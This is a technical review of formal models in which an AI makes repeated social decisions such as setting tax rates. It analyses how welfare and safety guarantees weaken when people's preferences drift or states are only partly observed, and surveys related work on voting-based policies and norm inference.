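# Fixed preferences and full observation in formal models of AI-run social decisions

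## The model and the welfare guarantee it offers

Formal models of AI-run social decisions describe an artificial agent that repeatedly makes choices for a whole population, such as setting tax rates or public spending. Each choice changes the condition of the society, and a numerical measure of welfare tracks how well people fare afterwards. Researchers build such models to find out whether it can be proved, before the agent starts work, that its choices will be close to the best ones open to the society. The models combine two older theories: the theory of sequential decisions under uncertainty, which underlies much of robotics and machine learning, and social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective judgment.

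Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, offer the clearest proof of this kind. The proof assumes that people never change their preferences and that they can fully observe a state of society before they report how well off they would be in it. No actual society meets either condition. This section describes the model first, because how much the guarantee weakens without these conditions depends on where the model uses them.

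### Decision processes, utilities and welfare

Suppose a country lets an AI set its income tax rate once a year. Berdoz and Wattenhofer motivate their work with a similar case, in which a parliament sets tax rates and spending at intervals, but its few representatives cannot absorb all the economic data or listen to millions of people, so they make educated guesses.

The standard mathematical description of the AI's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. A state here is a social state, a full description of the society and its environment at one time, including the condition of every person. An action is a tax rate. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible state next year, given this year's state and the chosen rate. Raising the rate from 30 to 35 percent might lead with probability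 0.7 to a state with shorter hospital queues, and with probability 0.3 to one in which several large employers have left. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the past matters only through its effect on the present state. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the discount factor, γ, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten years away counts for about a third of the same reward today.

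A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. Its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy forever. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach.

In an ordinary decision process, the reward is given. A society has no such number, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct one from individual utilities. A utility function assigns to each social state a number for how well off one person is in it. A theorem by the economist Gerard Debreu guarantees that such a function exists if the person can compare any two states, compares them consistently, and does not judge nearly identical states very differently. But any transformation that keeps the states in the same order yields an equally valid function, so the theorem does not justify statements such as "the tax cut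 helps Alice more than it hurts Bob". Averaging people's utilities requires such comparisons, so the model has to assume that they are meaningful.

A welfare function combines everyone's utilities in a state into one number. Berdoz and Wattenhofer ask for five properties in the underlying rule for ranking states. It must work whatever utilities people happen to have, and it must use no more information than those utilities carry. Its ranking of two states must not depend on which other states are on offer. If everyone is better off in one state than in another, that state must rank higher, and exchanging the names of two people must change nothing. With some small technical additions, these properties leave only the family of power means:

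W_q(s) = [ (u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N ]^(1/q)

where u₁ to u_N are the utility functions of the N members of the society. The parameter q governs how much the badly off count. Take three people with utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At q = 1, the utilitarian rule, welfare is the plain average, 0.5. At q = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which gives 0.43, and at q = −1 it gives 0.36. As q falls towards minus infinity, welfare approaches 0.2, the utility of the worst-off person, which is the egalitarian rule.

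The modeller cannot choose q freely. The average makes sense if people's utilities share a common unit. The modeller can use the whole family only if utilities are on a ratio scale, where it is meaningful to say that Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice. If utilities are not comparable between people at all, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out every candidate.

### How the AI plans

In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's social Markov decision process, the reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next social state. All utilities lie between U_min and U_max, and ΔU is the difference between these bounds. The AI's objective is the expected total of discounted welfare, which counts next year's welfare in full, the following year's multiplied by γ, the third year's multiplied by γ², and so on. With utilities between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this total lies between 0 and 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer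 define an agent as aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximize the expected total.

The definition makes alignment a quantity that one can reason about in advance. Under most current tests, an AI system counts as aligned until it misbehaves, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider that too late to discover misalignment in an agent that governs. Because their quantity equals the value function of an ordinary decision process, many existing theorems apply to it.

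The AI cannot compute the maximum directly because nobody knows the true transition probabilities or the utilities of a whole population in a state that does not yet exist. A government cannot learn the probabilities by trying every tax rate many times in every state of the economy, so the AI plans with a world model, which estimates the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. To estimate the population's utilities, Berdoz and Wattenhofer use assessors, a random sample of n of the N people, who report their utilities for predicted future states. To score a tax rate, the AI draws K possible next states from the world model, collects the assessors' utilities for each, applies W_q, and averages over the K draws.

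To account for later years, the planning rule adapts sparse sampling, an algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng. To evaluate a tax rate to a depth of H years, the AI starts with the one-year score, then draws C further samples of the next state from the world model. For each sampled state, it evaluates every available rate to a depth of H − 1 years and keeps the highest estimate. It averages these C estimates, multiplies the average by γ, and adds the result to the one-year score. The recursion stops at depth zero, where the estimate is 0. The AI applies the rate with the highest estimate and repeats the process a year later from the state the society has reached.

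The number of futures the rule must sample depends on the required accuracy and the number of actions, but not on the number of possible social states, which may be infinite. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy with this property computable, but they do not claim that it is efficient.

### The existence theorem

A policy is probably approximately aligned if, in any given state, its expected discounted welfare lies within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem covers any positive tolerance ε, any δ from 0 up to (but excluding) 1, and any finite q. It asserts that a computable policy of this kind exists if the world model is accurate enough. The measure of accuracy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two coincide. For every state and every action, the divergence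 between the true and the modelled probabilities must be smaller than

ε² (1 − γ)⁶ / (8 ΔU²).

Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the form above in their conference slides. The main theorem in the paper gives the same limit, but it has a fourth power and uses the range of total welfare, ΔU/(1 − γ), in place of ΔU.

Take γ = 0.9 and ΔU = 1, so that total welfare has a range of 10, and let ε = 1. The AI may then fall short of the best possible welfare by up to a tenth of that range, which is not a demanding standard. Yet (1 − γ)⁶ is one millionth, and the limit on the divergence is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. By Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses, the probabilities that two distributions give any event differ by at most the square root of half their divergence, which here is 0.00025. If the world model puts the chance that employers leave after a tax rise at 30 percent, the true chance must lie between 29.975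 and 30.025 percent. The same precision must hold for every other event, after every action, in every state.

This gets worse as the distant future counts for more. In the rows below, the tolerance stays at a tenth of the range of total welfare, with ΔU = 1.

| Discount factor γ | Range of total welfare | Tolerance ε | Limit on the divergence | Largest error in any probability (percentage points) |
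|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00025 |

The sixth power comes from three ways in which errors grow, each of which contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). A wrong probability distorts the estimated value of the whole future, whose range is 1/(1 − γ) times that of a single year. The recursion adds up these distortions over its levels, and the AI then acts on the distorted estimates year after year. The error grows with the square root of the divergence, so solving for the divergence squares all three factors.

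Even with a perfect world model, the guarantee would be hard to obtain. Suppose the model has no error, the AI chooses between just two tax rates, and δ = 0.05, with γ = 0.9, ΔU = 1 and ε = 1 as before. The theorem's formulas then give a planning horizon of 64 years and about 740 million sampled next states for each one-year score. The total number of states to sample in the tree of futures has some 700 digits. For the average (q = 1) in a country of ten million people, the formula gives 9.93 million assessors, almost the whole population, because the sample has to be accurate enough for the estimates to hold throughout that tree. These figures come from worst-case bounds and are sufficient but not necessary, so a better algorithm might need far less. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves think it unlikely that such policies could serve as a primary tool for social decisions.

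Other values of q require even more assessors. With utilities between 0.01 and 1 and a very large population, the geometric mean requires roughly twenty times as many as the average does. The theorem does not cover the strictly egalitarian rule, which defines welfare as the utility of the worst-off person. A random sample of 1 percent of the population misses that person 99 times out of 100.

### Safe policies and the action filter

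Because of these difficulties, Berdoz and Wattenhofer set a weaker goal. A safe policy takes only actions after which the society can still expect discounted welfare of at least a set floor, ω, assuming the best possible policy takes over from the next state. This must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for any current state. The requirement is meant to keep the society out of what they call destructive states, where immediate satisfaction may be high but no policy can bring expected welfare back up to the floor.

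The attraction of this goal is that the proposals can come from any agent at all. A black-box policy, for instance one that runs on a large language model, proposes tax rates, and a filter removes those that the planning rule cannot certify. A rate passes only if its estimated value is at least

γω + U_max + α.

The threshold follows from the true value of an action, which is the welfare expected next year plus γ times the value of the best continuation. The continuation is therefore worth at least ω exactly when the action's value is at least γω plus next year's welfare. Next year's welfare cannot exceed U_max, so the filter uses U_max as a safe upper bound. The margin α allows for errors in the world model and in sampling, and for the years beyond the planning depth.

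With γ = 0.9, utilities between 0 and 1, and a floor of 5, the threshold is 5.5 + α, on a scale that ends at 10. A tax rate that would bring welfare of 0.6 next year and a best continuation worth 5.2 is safe by the definition, but its value is 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.28, so the filter rejects it even if α is zero. The world model contributes 2ΔU√(d/2)/(1 − γ)² to α when d, the largest divergence over all states and actions, is small. When d reaches about 0.001, this contribution is 4.5, which alone raises the threshold to 10. With a less accurate model, the filter blocks every action in every state. This tolerance is about 8,000 times looser than the one for near-optimal welfare, but it still limits the error in any probability to about two percentage points. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that if the world model is poor enough, the safe policy refuses to take any action.

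After the filter removes some actions, the probabilities of the remaining actions must be rescaled to sum to one, but the paper's formula for this contains a slip. It divides each permitted action's probability by 1 − Π, where Π is the total probability that the black-box policy gives to the permitted actions. Suppose the black box gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tax rates and the filter removes the third, so that Π = 0.8. Dividing by 0.2 yields 2.5 and 1.5, which cannot be probabilities, while dividing by Π yields 0.625 and 0.375, which sum to one. The version that Berdoz and Wattenhofer published in the conference proceedings contains the same slip. It does not affect the theorem, since safety depends on which actions keep a positive probability and not on how large that probability is, but anyone who implements the filter should divide by Π.

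On their project page, Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a safe policy as one whose every action keeps social welfare above a threshold. The formal definition is weaker, because it averages welfare over the possible next states. An action that leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 meets a threshold of 5, even though it ruins the society half the time. They also remark that if the filter ever leaves no action and the AI stops, the society is with high probability not in a destructive state. The threshold does not by itself support this claim, again because it applies only to an average. The model also assigns no consequences to stopping, although a country left without a tax rate would soon face some.

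### What the guarantee assumes about people

All of the above relies on both of the paper's assumptions about people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that an agent has to give assurances that its future actions will serve the society's interests, and that this "becomes ill-defined if these interests evolve with time". They therefore assume that the population and the utility functions are constant, so that u_i(s; t) = u_i(s; t′) for every person i, every state s and any two times t and t′. They also assume that the meaning of utilities is constant. If a person's utility for one state today is at least as high as their utility for another state in ten years, then their welfare is at least as high in the first case. The welfare function also stays the same, and only the method of breaking ties between equally good states may change.

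Constant utility functions mean that a person never comes to judge the same social state differently, for instance by starting to care more about public parks than about take-home pay. Her utility can still change when the state does. A worker who loses her job ends up with a lower utility, because her job is part of the social state. The constant population excludes births, deaths and migration, which in the example above means none of them occur for 64 years, most of a human lifetime.

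Berdoz and Wattenhofer state the assumption about observation only among the paper's limitations, where they write that "individuals can observe and evaluate the entire social states when reporting their utilities". An assessor who receives a description of the country under a 35 percent tax rate has to understand all of it, including whatever parts will affect her own life, and assign it a number.

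The model also requires the planner to observe the social state fully, which the paper builds into its definitions without listing it as a limitation. Both the policy and the world model take the current state as input, so the AI has to know that state before it can plan. This requirement can fail while the one on assessors holds, and vice versa. A tax AI may have no figures for undeclared work even though every assessor judges the predicted states correctly. Or it may have perfect records while the assessors, given a forecast of the entire economy, read only the part about their own income and guess the rest. Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose extending their analysis with the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker receives signals about the state instead of the state itself. In its usual form, that framework deals with the planner's incomplete information,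 whereas the limitation they describe concerns the assessors.

Of the other weaknesses they acknowledge, they regard the world model as the main practical challenge, because the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, which one can measure exactly only by knowing the true probabilities. They suggest using a conservative estimate instead. They consider the comparability of people's utilities a philosophical question that is outside the paper's scope and common to all systems that rely on human feedback. The theorems require many samples when q is not 1 or γ is close to 1, and this is hard to improve, though assumptions about how utilities are distributed might help. They grant that the assumption of static preferences is open to challenge, but find it unclear how to model evolving preferences, let alone include them in the analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite earlier decision processes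 with changing preferences but set them aside as a significantly different setting.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) also assumes fixed preferences. It models a single decision process in which everyone shares the states, actions and transition probabilities, but each person has their own reward function. Adding up rewards across people is a problem because the result depends on the scale used for each person. If one person gains 3 from a tax rise and another loses 2, the total is higher with the rise. If the second person's rewards are written on a scale twice as large, the loss becomes 4 and the total is higher without the rise, although neither person's ranking of policies has changed. Alamdari and colleagues therefore work with rankings. They represent each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, so the set of all policies forms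 a geometric shape with a volume. They then score a policy for each person by the share of that volume made up of policies the person likes less. Voting rules can be applied to these shares. The Borda count, for example, picks the policy with the largest sum of shares over all people. This removes the need for comparable utilities, on which Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee depends. The other assumptions are nearly unchanged: each reward function depends on the state and action but not on the date, these functions are assumed to be accurately known, and the collective policy still chooses its actions by observing the full current state.

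## Which steps of the guarantee fail, and how much drift costs

Six steps of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof depend on fixed preferences, full observation, or both. Without these assumptions, some of the steps become false. Others remain mathematically true, but the welfare they refer to is no longer the welfare people will have.

### The proof, step by step

| Step | What it assumes | What follows if the assumption fails |
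|---|---|---|
| Definition of the reward | Each person has one utility for each social state, whatever the date, and reports it after seeing the whole state | The reward depends on the date, or on what the assessors happened to notice |
| Lemma 1: expected discounted welfare equals the value of a policy | The reward depends only on the state and the action | The equality holds for the welfare that people reported, which may differ from the welfare they will have |
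| Lemma 5: a sample of assessors represents the population | The assessors belong to the population whose welfare counts, and their reports are correct | More assessors give a more precise estimate of an outdated or mistaken figure |
| Lemma 6: a small error in the world model causes a small error in expected welfare | The AI knows the current state, and the same utilities apply to the forecast and to the outcome | Even a perfect world model can give the wrong expected welfare |
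| Recursion over future states | A state has the same value at every depth of the tree of futures | The error grows with depth |
| Safety threshold | The utilities behind the estimate are those that people will hold later | An action can pass the filter and still lead below the floor |

The utility functions in the reward formula do not depend on time. If tastes change, the formula needs a separate set of utility functions for each year, and the same tax rate in the same state can have a different reward in 2040 than in 2030. Incomplete observation distorts the reward even if the utility functions are constant, because an assessor who overlooks part of a predicted state reports a number that is not her utility for that state.

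The proof of Lemma 1 only rearranges expectations, so it also works for rewards that depend on the date. The value of a state then depends on the date too, whereas the standard theorems about decision processes give each state a single value. Adding the date to the state would make those theorems apply again, but the AI would still need to know the utility functions for future years.

Lemma 5 is about a fixed list of N numbers, the utilities of the society's N members in one state. It bounds the chance that the power mean of a random sample differs from that of the whole list by more than a given amount, and the error is zero when the sample includes everyone. But the AI collects these numbers when it plans, and in the earlier example with γ = 0.9 it plans 64 years ahead. Even a survey of every citizen in 2026 would measure only what people think that year of a state that may arrive in 2090.

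Lemma 6 deals with the world model. Let f be a function that assigns each state a number between f_min and f_max, and let d be the KL divergence between the true and the modelled probabilities of the next state. The expected value of f under the two sets of probabilities then differs by at most

2 (f_max − f_min) √(d/2).

The proof applies the lemma once with f as the welfare of the next state and once with f as the value of the best continuation. Each time, the true and modelled expectations use the same f. If tastes have changed by the time the state arrives, the true expectation uses a different f, and the discrepancy remains even when d is zero. The lemma also compares the two sets of probabilities for the same current state. An AI without figures for undeclared work starts every forecast from an inaccurate picture of the economy, and d does not measure this error.

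The lemma's bound is also twice as large as it needs to be, because the proof measures f from the bottom of its range instead of the middle. Halving the bound quadruples the divergence that the main theorem allows, from 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

The recursion adds six errors at each level of the tree. Two come from the world model, two from the finite number of sampled states, one from the sampling of assessors, and one from the level below. If e is the sum of the errors that arise at one level, the total stays below about e/(1 − γ), because each level discounts the error it inherits by γ. This bound holds only if e is the same at every level. Under drift, the reports are more out of date the deeper the AI looks, so the error grows with each level.

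The proof leaves little room for such an error. With γ = 0.9, ΔU = 1, ε = 1 and a perfect world model, it allows an error of about 0.00125 from sampling assessors and the same amount from sampling next states in each one-year score. A drift of 0.01 in average welfare over one year is eight times either amount. The AI would sample 740 million next states per score to remove an error much smaller than that drift.

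The proof also makes a harmless mistake in the recursion, which ends with an estimate of 0. It bounds the error of this estimate by ΔU/(1 − γ), which is correct only if U_min is zero, since the true value can be as high as U_max/(1 − γ). The mistake lowers the estimates of all actions by the same amount, so the AI's choice stays the same and the safety filter becomes slightly stricter.

### Two bounds on the loss

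The bounds in this part were derived for this report. They assume that the AI has a perfect world model and plans without sampling error, in order to isolate errors in the welfare measure.

Suppose the AI plans with a welfare measure that is wrong by at most η in every state, and that this error does not grow over time. For any policy, discounted welfare under the AI's measure then differs from true discounted welfare by at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ). The AI's chosen policy may be worth less than the AI thinks by this amount, and the truly best policy may be worth more than the AI thinks by the same amount. The AI therefore loses at most

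2η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 on a range of 10. This static bound also applies to assessors who misjudge states they see only in part, if there is a known limit on how far their misjudgments shift the welfare figure.

Now suppose that the measure is exact on the day people answer, but that average welfare (q = 1) in each state then changes by up to η per year. After t years the error can reach tη. Welfare in year t has weight γ^(t−1) in the total, so for any policy the total error is at most η(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …), or η/(1 − γ)². As before, the possible loss is twice as large. A plan fixed at the start loses at most

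2η/(1 − γ)².

With the same numbers, this drift bound is 2, a fifth of the whole range. It is ten times the static bound because the average age of a report, weighted by the discount factor, is ten years when the welfare it predicts occurs.

| Discount factor γ | Range of total welfare | Static bound, η = 0.01 | Drift bound, η = 0.01 per year | Largest yearly drift that keeps the loss within a tenth of the range |
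|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99 the drift bound exceeds the range, so it guarantees nothing.

A society can come very close to the worst case. Suppose it must choose permanently between a motorway network and a rail network. People today rate life with either at about 0.5 on average, with motorways very slightly ahead. Each year, the rating for motorways falls by 0.01 and the rating for rail rises by 0.01, until they reach 0 and 1. The AI builds the motorways and forgoes 1.99 in welfare.

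Most drift would cause a smaller loss than this. If people come to rate every state 0.01 higher each year, the order of the plans stays the same and there is no loss. Drift causes a large loss when it raises the value of the plans the AI rejected relative to the plan it chose.

### Why other welfare functions can be more sensitive

Both bounds hold for any q if η measures the change in welfare itself. The difficulty is deriving η from changes in individual utilities. This is easy for the average. If nobody's utility changes by more than 0.01, the average cannot change by more than 0.01, and increases and decreases in individual utilities offset each other.

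Neither is true when q is below 1, because the welfare function then gives extra weight to people with low utilities. In the earlier example, three people have utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the lowest drops to 0.1 and the highest rises to 0.9, the average stays at 0.5, but welfare at q = −1 falls from 0.36 to 0.23. If instead all three utilities fall by 0.01, welfare at q = −1 falls by almost 0.014.

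The effect is strongest when some utilities are close to zero. Suppose half of a population has a utility of 0.01 and the other half has 1. If the lower utility rises to 0.02, the average rises by only 0.005, but the geometric mean (q = 0) rises by about 0.04, from 0.10 to 0.14. For such a welfare function, one can therefore infer little about η from a limit on how much individual utilities change, unless one also knows how low the lowest utilities are.

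### Asking people again

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planning rule starts over each year, so it would be natural to survey the assessors each year too. The date of the survey makes no difference if utilities are fixed, but if they drift, a new survey replaces outdated reports with current ones.

How much this helps depends on how long a decision's effects last. If each year's decision affects only the next year's welfare, the AI always acts on reports that are one year old. It loses at most 2η per year, and the bound on its total loss falls from the drift bound of 2 to the static bound of 0.2. In the motorway example, the next survey shows the AI that opinion has begun to move against what it has built, but the society cannot reverse its choice.

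New surveys also don't correct the forecasts, because each year's plan still treats that year's tastes as permanent, even if everyone can see where they are heading. Robert Strotz analysed this kind of planner in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a person who makes the best plan for the years ahead but later no longer wants to follow it, despite having learned nothing new. Some people ignore the coming change, so they make a new plan at every date and keep abandoning the old one. Those who foresee it can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually be willing to follow.

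In Strotz's analysis, the conflict comes from how people discount the future. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a constant discount factor, which avoids that source of conflict, but changing utilities bring the conflict back. An AI that surveys people every year and assumes each time that their answers will never change is like Strotz's planner who ignores the change.

Such an AI can even do worse than one that never asks again. Suppose a country can build a rail line or a motorway. Each takes a year to build, during which average welfare is 0.50, and opens the year after. Once open, it gives welfare of 0.53 in years when people favour it and 0.51 in years when they favour the other. People favour the rail line in the first year, the motorway in the second, and continue to alternate each year.

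Just before the line opens, the AI surveys the population and finds that people now favour a motorway. With γ = 0.9, opening the line looks worth 0.51 a year forever, or 5.1 in total. Scrapping it for a motorway looks worth 0.50 for one more year and 0.53 a year from then on, or 5.27 in total. The AI scraps the line, and a year later it scraps the motorway for the same reason. Nothing ever opens, and total welfare is 5.0. Sticking to the first plan would have given 5.18. The example is contrived, but less regular swings in opinion can have the same effect.

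The proof's method gives a very weak guarantee for yearly replanning. By Lemma 7, an AI that misjudges the value of its actions by up to x every year loses at most about 2x/(1 − γ). If the AI takes today's tastes as permanent, x is η/(1 − γ)² and the bound is 2η/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the bound is 20, twice the range of total welfare. With the same γ, it is at most 1 only if average welfare drifts by no more than 0.0005 a year. The true loss may be far smaller, but proving that would take further assumptions about how tastes change or how easily the society can reverse its decisions.

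An AI needs a model of how people's tastes change in order to predict those changes, and the social Markov decision process lacks one. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment research, describes one possible model, in which people's values are a hidden state that changes according to its own probabilities and the AI receives only observations of it. The model assigns utility to a whole sequence of states and actions. If that utility cannot be written as a sum of yearly rewards, Lemma 1 no longer applies.

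### Newcomers and the safety floor

Births, deaths and migration change average welfare even if no individual's tastes change. If newcomers replace 1 percent of a population of constant size each year, average welfare in any state can change by up to 0.01 a year when ΔU = 1, and the drift bound is again 2. If the newcomers' utilities differ on average by only 0.1 from those of the people they replace, average welfare changes by at most 0.001 a year and the bound is 0.2.

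Over the 64-year planning horizon, however, newcomers would grow to 47 percent of the population, and the AI cannot survey people who do not exist yet. If the population also grows or shrinks, average utility becomes a questionable objective. Adding people with a utility of 0.4 to a society with an average of 0.6 lowers measured welfare, even if existing members are as well off as before.

The safe policy depends on the utility scale in another way, because its floor ω is an absolute amount of welfare. Suppose the best any policy can do is keep the society in a state that people now rate at 0.6. With fixed preferences and γ = 0.9, every continuation from there is worth 6, above the earlier example's floor of 5. The action that keeps the society there passes the filter's threshold of 5.5 + α if α is at most 0.5.

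Now suppose people rate every state 0.01 lower each year, perhaps because they expect more from life than they used to. The continuation that starts next year is then worth 4.9. The action is unsafe by Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, even though roads, wages and hospitals are exactly as the AI predicted. This uniform drift leaves the policy near-optimal, because it doesn't change the order of the plans, but it can take the whole society below the floor.

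The AI could allow for drift by raising the threshold by η/(1 − γ)², the largest error that drift can cause in an action's estimated value. In this example, that error is 1, so the threshold rises to 6.5 + α on a scale that ends at 10. Once drift reaches 0.045 a year, the filter blocks every action even if α is zero.

Ratings can also drift upwards. People who have grown used to long hospital queues may give 0.6 to a state that they would once have given 0.4. The state's value is 6 under the new ratings, so a filter that uses them may let the AI keep the society there, even though its value under the old ratings is 4, which is below the floor. Whoever sets ω must therefore also specify whose ratings count and from what year.

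### Experiments with fixed targets and moving norms

The experiments closest to this problem concern personal assistants rather than governments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 users, each with an AI assistant, over 10,000 steps. Sixty numbers represent a user's values, and another 60 represent the values that would serve the user best under current conditions. These conditions drift by 0.002 per step. At each step, users move 5 percent of the way towards the best values and also move towards the average values of their neighbours.

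The assistant keeps its own model of the user's values and, at each step, moves it a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values also move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's model. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user. Both fractions are 10 percent by default. Unlike the drift considered so far, this change in the user's values depends on the AI.

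Tomašev and colleagues show that when conditions change at a constant speed v, the assistant's model settles at a distance of v/λ behind the user. With the default settings, this distance is 0.02, or ten steps of drift. An assistant that updates gradually therefore acts as if its information were ten steps old, however weak its influence on the user. By their formula, that influence increases the user's own lag behind conditions from 0.04 without any influence to 0.08 with the default α. With the same α and λ at 1 percent, the user's lag is 0.44.

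An assistant with a permanently fixed target corresponds to λ = 0. The equations then imply that the lag keeps growing. With the default α, users' values move only a third as fast as conditions change. For assistants that do update, Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error rises with α, so under steady drift any positive level of influence adds error.

Tomašev and colleagues also tested sudden changes by applying a shock of size 0.8 to the best values and counting the steps until average utility returned to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with larger α, and the time rose steeply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a separate run of 150 steps with a shock of 1.5 at step 30, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5, whom they describe as trapped, stayed far from the new best values.

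That description is too strong, because the paper's stability theorem implies that both groups eventually recover if conditions stay constant after the shock. With the default settings, the slowest part of the error takes about 46 steps to shrink to 37 percent of its size when α is 0.1, and about 128 steps when α is 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, too early to distinguish a trap from a slow recovery.

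The model can also represent written principles that a developer sets once for all users. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose best values lie at +1 and −1, with the principles at 0. Suppose the principles influence the assistant's model as strongly as the user's values do, and the groups do not influence each other. With the default settings, the formula then puts the groups at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway between each group's best values and the principles.

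As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant's influence weaken whenever users are far from the best values. In simulation this frees users after a shock, but λ has to rise at the same time. If it stays low, the assistant's outdated model later pulls users partway back. The remedy also requires the assistant to know the best values, and they acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. Their model also assumes that people should follow every change in conditions, although holding on to older values may protect a society whose norms are changing for the worse. Because the model's population is fixed, the results apply only within a generation.

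A system that does not ask people about their norms has to infer them from behaviour. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models in answering difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden rule, one of 48 used in the study, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. They shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if it followed the rule too. When the newcomer had only a record of the last ten debates, it largely failed to learn the rules, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Adding a component that edited its answers to fit the group's rule helped, but the newcomer then also copied habits that the other models did not enforce. Each group's rule stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested how well models learn an unfamiliar norm, which is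 easier than noticing that a familiar one has changed.

Stronger models seem better at telling norms from habits. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can complete a task while following norms that they have to infer from the agents around them. For eight norms that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, the testers gave all the surrounding agents an additional, irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Inference remained the main obstacle across the benchmark. When the testers told GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, its rate of completing the task while following the norm rose to 90.7 percent. For an AI that has to keep up with changing norms, this favours asking people what the norms are over inferring them from behaviour.

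## Making preferences part of the state

In the motorway example, the AI forgoes 1.99 in welfare because its description of the country covers roads and railways but leaves out how people's opinions of them are changing. If the social state also recorded people's current preferences, and the AI knew the probabilities with which those preferences change, the AI would foresee the turn towards rail before it built anything. The reward would again depend only on the state and the action, as Lemma 1 requires.

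Most of the research on this idea comes from voting theory, where the state usually records preferences and nothing else.

### Voting rules as policies

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) introduced the social choice MDP. Its running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with more than five million members and a handful of staff. MoveOn repeatedly picks a cause to campaign for, and each campaign changes which causes its members care about next.

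Each of the n members ranks the m causes, which the model calls alternatives. A profile lists everyone's rankings at one time, and this profile is the state. An action is the choice of one alternative. Each member then moves to a new ranking, or keeps her old one, with probabilities that depend only on her present ranking and on the chosen alternative. Members move independently of each other, so the probability of a new profile s′ is a product:

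P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | s₁, a) × … × P_n(s′_n | s_n, a)

where s_i is member i's ranking in profile s. If the chosen alternative makes no difference to these probabilities, the model describes preference drift. If it does make a difference, the model describes preference influence. *Propagational Proxy Voting* (2025) has a similar feature: voters delegate votes to each other over several rounds, and the outcome of each round changes their preferences.

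A policy in this model assigns an alternative to every profile, just as a voting rule does. Policy designers can therefore draw on two centuries of work on which voting rules are acceptable.

Besides treating preferences differently, the model differs from Berdoz and Wattenhofer's in that its state contains no hospitals, wages or roads, and its reward need not measure welfare. Parkes and Procaccia suggest, for instance, a reward of 1 whenever the group picks the designer's favourite alternative, or whenever it picks a Condorcet winner, an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others.

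### How many profiles there are

There are m! ways to rank m alternatives, so the rankings of n people can form (m!)ⁿ different profiles. With three alternatives and ten people, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 profiles.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number of states by sorting people into types. People of the same type have the same probabilities of changing from one ranking to another, though their current rankings may differ. If the reward also does not depend on who holds which ranking, the planner only needs to know how many people of each type hold each ranking. For ten people of one type, there are 3,003 ways to divide them among the six rankings, few enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly.

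| People | Alternatives | Profiles | Ways to divide people among rankings, one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 10 | 4 | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 92,561,040 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.4 × 10⁷⁷⁸ | 8.5 × 10¹² |

The reduction depends on how many types there are. Two types of five people each give 63,504 combinations, but if each of the ten people has a different type, the number stays at 60,466,176.

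With a fixed number of alternatives and types, the computing time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Parkes and Procaccia argue that these conditions suit MoveOn, which has millions of members but few causes. But with three causes and a single type, the number of states grows with roughly the fifth power of the membership, so five million members give about 2.6 × 10³¹ states. The planner could reduce this to 53,130 states by recording only the share of members who hold each ranking, in steps of 5 percent, though the resulting policy would no longer be exactly optimal.

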